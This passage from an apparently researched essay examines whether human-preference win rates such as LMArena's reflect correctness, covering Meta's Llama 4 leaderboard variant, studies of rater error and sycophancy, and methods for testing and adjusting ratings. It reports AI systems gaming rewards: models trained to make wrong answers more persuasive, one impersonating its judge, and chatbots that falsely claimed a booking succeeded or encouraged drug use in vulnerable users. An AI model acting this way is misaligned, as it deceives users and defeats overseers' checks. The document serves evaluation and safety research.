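The best-known case of tuning a model for the leaderboard happened just before the paper appeared. Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised that the mid-sized model, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on LMArena, which was enough for second place. The announcement credited the score to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the Maverick that people could download. Meta's materials described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

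LMArena responded within days in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. It said that Meta should have made clearer that the version on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also released more than 2,000 of that version's battles for inspection and announced a change to its rules. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the answers in these battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April.

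Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test sets. A developer can tune a model to please voters without training it on test sets, so the denial doesn't show how Meta produced the experimental version. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

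It isn't public whether Meta trained the experimental version on Arena votes, wrote its style by hand or picked it from the 27 variants. It is also unclear how much of its success came from style. When LMArena adjusted its ratings for features such as length and formatting, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. The rest of its lead over the downloadable version could have come from a friendlier tone, which the adjustment may not capture, or from better answers.

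Arena now lists a model shortly before its public release only if the developer confirms in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

### What to ask the developer

These cases suggest five questions for anyone who presents a win rate:

1. What human feedback went into training, directly or through a reward model, and did any of it come from the site, users or contractors behind the win rate? A good answer names the datasets, as Nvidia's did, and covers prompts and synthetic data as well as votes.
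2. How many versions did the developer compare using votes or user feedback, and how did each one score?
3. Did the votes behind the published figure arrive before or after the developer chose this version?
4. Did raters see exactly the version that customers get, with the same system prompt?
5. Which results could have stopped the release, and did any of them point the other way? In the GPT-4o case, this question would have brought out the staff's doubts.

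A developer's refusal to answer limits what the win rate can support, but it doesn't show that the developer gamed the ranking, since companies keep training methods secret for ordinary commercial reasons. If the developer won't confirm that raters saw the released version, the win rate shouldn't count as evidence about the product at all, because two versions of a model can rank as far apart as Maverick's, which were separated by 30 places.

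If the number of variants is unknown, a reader can work out how many the developer could have tested before the lead stopped being convincing, as Yang and Chen recommend. If a model has 3,000 votes and its rival's rating is already well established, a 12-point lead is convincing at the usual 5% threshold only if the developer tested a single variant. A 15-point lead is convincing with up to 5 variants, and a 20-point lead with up to about 60. These figures assume that the variants are equally good and their luck is independent. If a lead would be convincing for any plausible number of variants, it matters little that the developer hasn't disclosed the number.

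If the source of a model's training feedback is unknown, it's safest to assume that the feedback resembles the votes behind the win rate. Training on human preferences is standard practice, and Arena shares conversations with the companies whose unreleased models it tests. Under that assumption, any claim that the model is more accurate needs support from results scored against ground truth.

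## Measuring how well raters tell right from wrong

The circularity argument begins with the claim that raters prefer some wrong answers to right ones. An evaluator can check this by having raters judge responses to known-answer items, which are questions with established answers. The results provide the two rates used in the approval formula, which are how often raters approve correct answers (T) and how often they approve wrong ones (F).

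### Setting up the test

1. Put questions with established answers to the models under comparison, and sort their answers into right and wrong. Errors that a researcher makes up may be easier to spot than a model's own.
2. Mix these items in with ordinary prompts, so that raters take no more care over them than usual.
3. Compute T and F separately for each model. A single accuracy figure can hide a serious problem. If 80% of the answers are right, a rater who approves everything is 80% accurate, with an F of 100%.
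4. For head-to-head comparisons, use pairs in which exactly one answer is right. Compute how often raters pick it when it comes from the new model, and again when it comes from the rival. In the invented example of the persuasive model, these shares were 85% and 55%.
5. Assign raters at random to different conditions, such as a normal time limit or none, and with or without web access.

If F falls when raters have more time, they could have caught the errors but were rushing. If it falls only when they can look things up, they lacked the knowledge. To correct a published approval rate, an evaluator needs T and F measured under the same conditions the original raters worked under, even if those conditions were poor.

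If F is near 40%, judging 100 wrong answers once each gives an estimate accurate to within about 10 percentage points, and judging 400 narrows that to about 5. Collecting more verdicts on the same few answers helps less than adding new ones, because some errors are much easier to see than others.

### How much error rates vary

In an experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each question had two possible answers. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but not run their own searches.

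| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right (T) | Agreed when it was wrong (F) | T − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Without sources, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so these figures are a poor guide to how people do on ordinary questions. The differences between the rows are more useful. Adding an explanation without sources raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. When participants saw such an explanation, they rated how well Theta justified its answers at an average of 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so those ratings would not have revealed Theta's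 errors.

Providing sources reduced participants' agreement with wrong answers, though they opened a link in only 26% of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Part of that gap may come from differences between people who check links and people who don't. The links also led to real, relevant pages, which a chatbot's citations don't always do.

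People did much better in a survey reported in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). In August 2025, 115 participants read 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain, rashes and heartburn. On average, 75% agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate one was accurate, so T − F was about 53 points. But only five answers were inaccurate, and F ranged from 11% for one about heartburn to 36% for one about a headache with disturbed vision. Denecke and Gabarron decided which answers were inaccurate themselves, without a clinician's review.

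T − F was −11 points in one setting and +53 in another, so an evaluator can't use a typical figure from published research. The evaluator has to measure it on known-answer items that resemble the questions used to compute the win rate.

### Why agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right

Evaluators often report the rate at which raters agree with each other as a sign of quality. High agreement is evidence that raters aren't clicking at random, but they can also agree on a wrong answer. If each rater independently has a 90% chance of approving a particular wrong answer, two raters will agree about it 82% of the time, almost always because both approved it.

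In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured agreement and accuracy on the same material. They asked 475 crowdworkers to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which high-quality raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. The crowdworkers could do research on the web. Their individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence, from an average of 5.5 ratings, was right 80.6% of the time.

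If every rater had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, independently of the other raters, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual figure was well below that because raters tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

Individual raters' accuracy without AI help also changed over time, rising to 82.7% in a later round with the same pool. Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to practice, but raters in that round's experiments averaged 13 sentences an hour, compared with 25 in the first round, so some of it may have come from taking longer. Error rates measured at the start of a project may therefore be out of date by the end.

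They also gave raters an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, showing raters only its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When it also showed its reasoning and verdict, raters did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. By the later round, even the quotations no longer helped. An evaluator who gives raters an AI assistant therefore needs to measure T and F with the assistant in use.

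### Confidence, flattery and citations

Known-answer items can also show which features of a wrong answer lead raters to approve it. Two of the best-known studies predate 2025 and used models that are now obsolete.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how a confident tone affects raters' ability to spot factual errors. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. They also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers underestimated the number of factual errors, and by more when the wording was assertive. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in the models' normal ones, although the researchers' own checks found fewer. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own annotations weren't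 strictly unbiased.

In a separate experiment with 900 answers, factual errors lowered the overall scores much less than refusals to answer did. Raters also tended to mark an answer as less factual if it belonged to a different question, despite instructions to judge its facts independently of the request. A poor overall impression seems to have made them more likely to report factual errors. Asking raters to score accuracy separately may therefore not be enough to make those scores independent of their overall approval.

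Tone made little difference in Denecke and Gabarron's medical survey. But participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased its answer, so the survey was a weak test of the effect of tone. Hosking and colleagues had checked that their raters noticed the difference in tone.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) studied answers that agree with a user's mistake. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space. For each, a model wrote a truthful reply explaining the mistake and a sycophantic reply defending it. To make the sycophantic replies convincing, the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each pair. They tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably for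 the harder misconceptions.

The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic reply higher than the truthful one 45% of the time. When the truthful reply was a correction with no explanation, it scored the sycophantic reply higher for 95% of all the misconceptions.

This was a demanding test, because few ordinary answers have been picked as the most persuasive of 4,096. It was too easy in another way, because the crowdworkers judged replies to somebody else's misconception, whereas visitors to Arena judge replies to their own prompts.

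Real votes suggest that people favour agreement only modestly overall, but much more in some situations. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to assess how far answers validated users' claims and whether those claims were sound. In 12,759 Arena comparisons, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable.

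For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a poor justification for treating someone badly, the gap was 23.4 points on Arena but only 3.4 points in a dataset from Anthropic's crowdworkers. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, it was −2.3, so annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotators' instructions and role explain part of the difference. The Arena votes don't prove that people chose answers because they were agreeable, since the two answers usually came from different models and differed in other ways too.

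Raters can prefer an answer for its citations even when those citations don't support its claims. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed votes on models that search the web and found that citations supporting a claim had a coefficient of 0.29 in predicting which answer people preferred, while irrelevant citations had a coefficient of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Raters who are given sources therefore won't necessarily check them, and an evaluator should record whether they open the links.

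### Surge AI's review of 500 votes

The least favorable published figure on Arena's voters comes from Surge AI, which reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case described in its undated post, voters preferred an answer that misplaced a line of Dorothy's in *The Wizard of Oz*. In another, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area.

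Surge sells expert rating to AI developers, so it benefits if they lose faith in free public votes. The post also gives almost no detail about Surge's method. It doesn't explain how Surge chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers could see the original vote, how they handled ties, or how often two reviewers disagreed. Some disagreement is normal. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT sometimes disagreed even though they all had the same instructions.

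The figure in the post's heading, "52% Wrong", is how often Surge's reviewers disagreed with the voters. It is an error rate only if the reviewers were always right, and many Arena prompts have no single right answer, so it shouldn't go into the formula as F. The two examples do show that voters sometimes reward checkable mistakes. A more useful review would cover only votes on questions with established answers and report how often the wrong answer won.

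### Choices that raters don't recognise as changed

Raters may not have a settled preference to report. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to each compare 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of the choices, a page showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it and asked them to explain why. In 91% of cases they didn't object, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Their explanations were about as long as their explanations of choices they had really made.

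Nine participants who hadn't objected to any of the swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some raters probably noticed and said nothing. The experiment also doesn't show that the original choices were wrong. But people readily defended an answer they had turned down moments earlier, so a written explanation is weak evidence that a rater compared the answers carefully.

Judge models have a similar problem. Wu had thirteen of them choose between two answers, then told them the other answer was much better and suggested they reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time.

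Wu also tested how much of a reward model's training data can be unreliable before the problem shows up in pairwise accuracy, the usual check. Pairwise accuracy is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that a rater chose. Wu randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs from a public dataset of human choices, then trained reward models on the altered data. Swapping 10% of the pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

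The damage was clearer in the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Swapping about 16% of the pairs halved that gap for a reward model with 86 million parameters, while halving it for one with 2 billion took swapping about 33%.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why accuracy hides this. Suppose raters would choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time. Swapping 10% of the choices at random reduces A's share to 74%, and swapping 30% reduces it to 62%. A is still ahead, so a reward model fitted to the data ranks it first and accuracy barely changes. But the best-fitting difference in scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05 and then to 0.49, which weakens the training signal.

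Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half the pairs had been swapped, a reward model trained on the original data scored the picks no better than random ones. The damaged model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it chose from more answers, so its developers would have seen apparent progress.

Raters' real mistakes are unlikely to be random. Raters are probably least reliable on close comparisons, and swapping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did far more damage than swapping the 30% with the widest gaps. If raters make the same mistake consistently, the reward model can learn it too, so pairwise accuracy may not fall. Only items with known answers would reveal the mistake.

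### When raters' standards change

Raters can also become stricter over time, so that an unchanged model appears to get worse. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, including only pairs of models with fixed versions. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall mean of 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that met often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

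The ranking of models was much steadier than the rate of "both are bad" votes. From January to August 2024, that rate rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those that picked a winner) averaged 66.5% and showed no trend.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and r the lowest quality the voter will accept. Then

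the voter marks both as bad if max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise picks the better answer. If the answers score 6 and 5 and the voter's threshold is 4, the first one wins. If the threshold rises to 7, the voter rejects both, though the first is still better than the second.

The researchers looked for other explanations, such as harder prompts and changes to the website. The upward trend appeared in all 28 versions of their analysis, ranging from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month. It also appeared when they compared votes from the same network address over time, so a change in who visits Arena can't explain all of it. Later newcomers were stricter from their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere.

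Absolute verdicts, such as "acceptable" or "both are bad", should therefore be reported with their date. If 70% of raters approved an old model in 2023 and 70% approve a new one now, the new one may be considerably better, because raters may have become stricter. Comparative verdicts are less affected, because a voter who becomes stricter applies the new standard to both answers. But the steady ranking doesn't show that voters picked the more accurate model. Chen and colleagues used Arena votes to identify the stronger model, so voters who consistently preferred charm would produce the same result.

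Evaluators can correct for the drift in absolute verdicts by keeping some unchanged reference models in the comparisons and measuring how much their rejection rate moves over the same months. If rejections rise by 10 points for the model of interest and by 9 points for the reference models, only 1 point might reflect a change in the model. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 fixed models, estimating the drift for each one only from pairs that didn't include it. The correction reduced the average rise in "both are bad" verdicts from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

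Reference models still face new prompts each month, so saved questions and answers make a stricter benchmark. Known-answer items can serve as this benchmark if the evaluator shows raters some of the same answers in every round. They can also help determine whether people have raised their standards or become better at spotting flaws, which Chen and colleagues couldn't tell from the votes. If raters have only raised their standards, T and F should both fall, but if they have become better at spotting flaws, F should fall while T stays about the same.

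## Testing whether training raised approval more than correctness

A central step in the circularity argument is that preference training made the model's wrong answers more convincing. An evaluator can test this by using known-answer items to measure T and F just before and just after that training, then comparing the results.

### Comparing a model before and after training

1. Have both versions answer the same questions, and grade every answer against ground truth.
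2. Mix the answers together and hide from raters which version wrote each one.
3. Assign the answers at random, and never show a rater the same question twice, because people may judge a question better the second time.
4. Compare the rise in approval with the rise in correctness.
5. Compute F for each version using only the questions that both versions got wrong.

Under the approval formula, a one-point rise in correctness adds at most one point of approval if T and F stay the same. So if approval rises more than correctness in step 4, T or F must have changed. A higher T is welcome, since it may mean the model explains its right answers better, but a higher F is worrying.

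Step 5 prevents a false alarm. Suppose a model gets 50 questions wrong. Twenty of its answers contain obvious errors, and raters approve 20% of those. The other 30 contain subtle errors, and raters approve half of them, so F is 38% overall. If training fixes the 20 obvious errors and changes nothing else, F rises to 50%, though no answer has become more persuasive. On the 30 questions that both versions got wrong, F correctly stays at 50%. This restricted figure is only for comparing versions, and an evaluator correcting a published approval rate still needs F across all of a version's wrong answers.

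### An experiment with reading and programming

Wen and colleagues ran this kind of test with real raters on two tasks, reading comprehension and programming. The programming problems came from a dataset called APPS. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Groups of three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the most popular wrong answer, and the model had to choose one and argue for it.

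They started from two models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, and fine-tuned them on example answers. This gave the "before" versions. They then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, with three different reward signals:

- For one reading model, they used a task-specific reward model, fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about such passages.
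- For the other reading model, they used a general reward model, fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, they used the crude rule that approved any program that passed the two simplest tests.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers to judge answers to reading questions and 20 students to judge programming answers, then dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. That left 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students. The freelancers had the full passage and three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes. Raters stated how confident they were that an answer was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts.

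| Reward signal | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | F, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points for the model trained with Arena votes.

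The F column covers only questions that both versions got wrong. There were roughly 100 of these in each comparison, so each increase has a margin of error of about 13 points. The increases are probably real, but their size is uncertain. In the first row, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than chance. Part of this comes from the scoring, which counted a rater who was unsure about a correct answer as having rejected it.

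Error rates rose for 71% of individual raters in the first comparison, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible raters don't explain the results. Raters didn't put in less effort either. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on ground truth and had people rate the models' answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and F rose much less than it had with the imperfect reward signals. This suggests that flaws in the reward signals, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger rise in F.

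### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Before the training, the reading model's arguments often had obvious flaws. It quoted evidence unrelated to its answer, or switched from defending one option to defending the other. Afterwards it stuck to one option and supported it with better-sounding evidence.

One question asked what redirecting funds towards open-access journals could achieve. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would gain money, and backed this with a supposed quotation about open access adding $16 billion a year to the US economy. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. It also concerned the national economy, not publishers' income. A rater still commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

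The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. They also contained fewer of the errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, raters easily found the error in the earlier version's program, which was neatly organised and passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests. The trained version's program passed 26.8%. Raters couldn't follow its logic, so they relied on a few tests of their own, all of which it passed.

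Wen and colleagues tried to avoid raters' mistakes by using a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector did little better than chance in their study, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### The 2025 re-examination

In 2025, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll published a re-examination of this experiment. They had meant to build on it, and at first they reproduced the reading result for the reward model based on Arena votes. But they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

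Fluri and colleagues traced the problem to the training code, which cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the originals, and it judged that 86% to 89% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model being trained therefore had little chance of working out the right answer. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it had no way to check the answer and could reward almost nothing except a convincing argument.

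Fluri and colleagues then reran the training, giving both the model and the reward model the full stories. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy went from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50%, the level of chance.

When Fluri and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was near chance. However, it no longer fell as reward rose, which it had done in the original setup. The choice of model or the prompts must therefore also have contributed to the original pattern, but Fluri and colleagues didn't separate their effects.

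They reran only one of the three setups and used no human raters, so they measured correctness but not F. They argue that a model must exploit its reward model before it can learn to exploit people, a point Wen and colleagues had also made. That makes a large rise in F after their repairs less likely, but still possible. Reward could have risen partly because the model was right more often and partly because its remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

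The programming result looks more reliable, but it also has faults. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Fluri and colleagues didn't rerun this setup, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional. A person with a few minutes can't check a long passage, so they imitated that person with a reward model that didn't see the passage. They said they had not rewarded deception itself or instructed the models to deceive anyone. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that many companies can't afford to train on full-length documents.

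This is a fair defence of the reward model but a weaker defence of cutting the stories. Hurried raters are a reason to train with a judge that hasn't read the story, but not to withhold the story from the model that has to answer. The paper's table of training inputs does leave out the story, but the paper calls the procedure standard, and many readers would have assumed that the model could read the story it was being asked about.

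The control run is also harder to interpret. If it used the same cut stories, the reading model could rarely have found the right answer by reading them, and may have improved by learning which options tend to look right.

The human measurements still show that people approved more of these models' wrong answers after training, and that their approval overstated the models' progress. The experiment can't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large it usually is. Fluri and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

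The results better fit the narrower claim that training favours persuasion when neither the model nor its judge can tell what is right. Someone assessing a win rate can therefore check what the judges in training could see. If they rated summaries without seeing the documents, or code without running it, there is more reason to expect that F rose.

### Training against a judge with the full question

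*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that avoids the problem of missing information, although its judge was an AI model and not a person. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Flash Lite, read each problem and solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The share of favourable votes was the reward. They had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

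Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, while reward kept rising. Over the same period, the judge's verdicts became a worse guide to correctness. The model had learned to write authoritatively, to declare problems flawed and to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions impersonated the judge in this way. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

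*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the same rise and fall in 2022 using a synthetic "gold" score, whereas the true score here came from actual correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge pick the better of two solutions, the format used to compute win rates. The model learned to exploit the judge faster in this format than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge chose partly for reasons other than correctness.

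The more successful remedy was to train a critic alongside the model to argue against each solution before the judge voted. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at about 75%, compared with 77% for training directly on the answer key. The critic needed a word limit because in early runs without one, it won almost every time by writing at length.

People would probably notice a fake verdict in a mathematical solution, so this trick may not work on human raters. But the experiment does show that a judge can stop checking answers carefully even when it has the full question and everything else it needs to check them.

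### Optimising for user feedback

Unlike most paid raters, users judge answers to their own questions and reveal a good deal about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might learn from such users. They trained small chatbots, mainly Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. Carroll later worked on the re-examination.

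In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking.

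In another scenario, users described a temptation such as drug use, and only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from how they described themselves. It encouraged them to give in and gave everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

A before-and-after test could easily miss this too. If F rose from 40% to 100% for 2% of raters and stayed at 40% for the rest, the average would rise by only 1.2 points, far less than the margin of error in Wen and colleagues' experiment. It therefore helps to report F separately for raters who might be easier to mislead, such as people new to a subject. The test questions also need to include the personal details that real users supply, since a model can't adapt to a rater without information about them.

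Williams and colleagues used simulated users, so their results are evidence of what training can produce, but much weaker evidence of what it usually produces. For support from real people, they cited Wen and colleagues' experiment, so the two studies don't provide separate evidence about human raters. OpenAI's GPT-4o update involved real users, but OpenAI never isolated the effect of their ratings.

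*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar before-and-after comparison that counted misleading language instead of wrong answers. After RLHF, the share of responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

Some newer evidence from real people addresses whether satisfaction tracks accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini different instructions and measured how accurate each version was when a simulated user kept pressing it to change its answers. Accuracy was 81.9% with instructions to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% with instructions to agree with the user.

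Next, 398 people either discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings of the unmodified version and the most agreeable one did not differ significantly. Anyone choosing by satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate version and had little reason to choose between the unmodified and most agreeable versions, whose accuracy under pressure differed by 51 points.

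The differences between versions came from instructions, not training. Participants also weren't asking the factual questions on which accuracy was low, so they may not have encountered many errors. The quality of their finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions either.

### When persuasion costs accuracy

The largest body of data on persuasion and accuracy comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 UK adults in which chatbots argued for positions on 707 political issues. They measured how far participants' views moved compared with a control group, and rated the accuracy of the chatbots' claims with an AI fact-checker that they had validated against professionals.

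They also trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. With two Llama models, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning the same models on persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

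The gap was wider between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as the same size but trained differently after the initial stage. The newer version moved opinions 3.5 points more, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

The number of claims seems to have persuaded people more than their inaccuracy did. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed a model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. When told to rely on facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. That is more than nine inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two.

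An evaluator can learn more by counting the false claims in each answer as well as grading its final verdict. A rater impressed by the amount of detail may reward an answer with more errors, even though the errors themselves don't make it more appealing.

These chatbots had instructions to persuade, which ordinary assistants don't have. Changing someone's political opinion is also different from getting them to approve an answer. The trade-off didn't always appear either, since among models given the same further training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

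### Choosing the "before" version

The result of a before-and-after test depends heavily on which version of the model is the "before". In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They ran three tests on each model. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In the other five it stayed the same or fell.

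Tülu 3 became more sycophantic before preference training began. On a test of how readily a model validates people who ask for advice, it scored 47.5% after its initial training on general text, 74.5% after fine-tuning on example conversations and 73.7% after preference training. Anyone who compared only the first and last scores would wrongly attribute the 26-point rise to preference training.

This is good evidence that preference training isn't always to blame, but it doesn't rule out circularity. Sycophancy isn't the same as F, and Yang and colleagues didn't have people judge whether answers were right. The preferences also weren't necessarily human. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in language research, those in the Tülu 3 data came from GPT-4-class AI judges. Raters' tastes can also enter during fine-tuning, if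 the example conversations come from an earlier chatbot already shaped by people's approval.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluation, summarises its result by saying that the effect depends on the direction of bias in the comparisons. If raters in a dataset reward corrections, training on their choices could make a model less sycophantic.

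Developers should therefore keep the version from immediately before preference training and compare it with the version from immediately after. Outsiders can usually test only released models, which differ in many ways at once. If F is higher for a new release than for the old one, they can't tell which part of the training caused the increase. They can still say that raters' approval now overstates the model's accuracy by more than it would have if F had stayed the same, and a buyer comparing the two releases may not need to know the cause.

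## Adjusting for length and formatting

A before-and-after test needs versions of a model that usually only its developer has. But an evaluator who has only the answers and votes can estimate how much of a model's lead is associated with longer and more heavily formatted answers. The usual method, style control, adds differences in length and formatting to the rating model and estimates the ratings with those differences held constant.

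### How style control works

Style control adds a term for each style feature to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β_A and β_B are the two models' ratings on a scale where one unit equals about 174 of Arena's points. Each z measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and each γ is that feature's regression weight. The four features in Arena's original version were length in tokens and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Chatbots produce the last three with markdown, plain-text symbols that the chat window displays as formatting.

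To get z, the evaluator first computes a relative difference:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

The relative length difference is 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, though both gaps are 20 tokens. Dividing each feature's differences by their standard deviation across all comparisons puts the four features on a common scale.

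A single regression estimates the ratings and the weights together. Because each model has its own rating, the weights depend mainly on how a model's results vary with the style of its answers. If models tend to beat the same rivals more often when their answers are longer than usual, length gets a positive weight, and models that always write long answers lose rating points.

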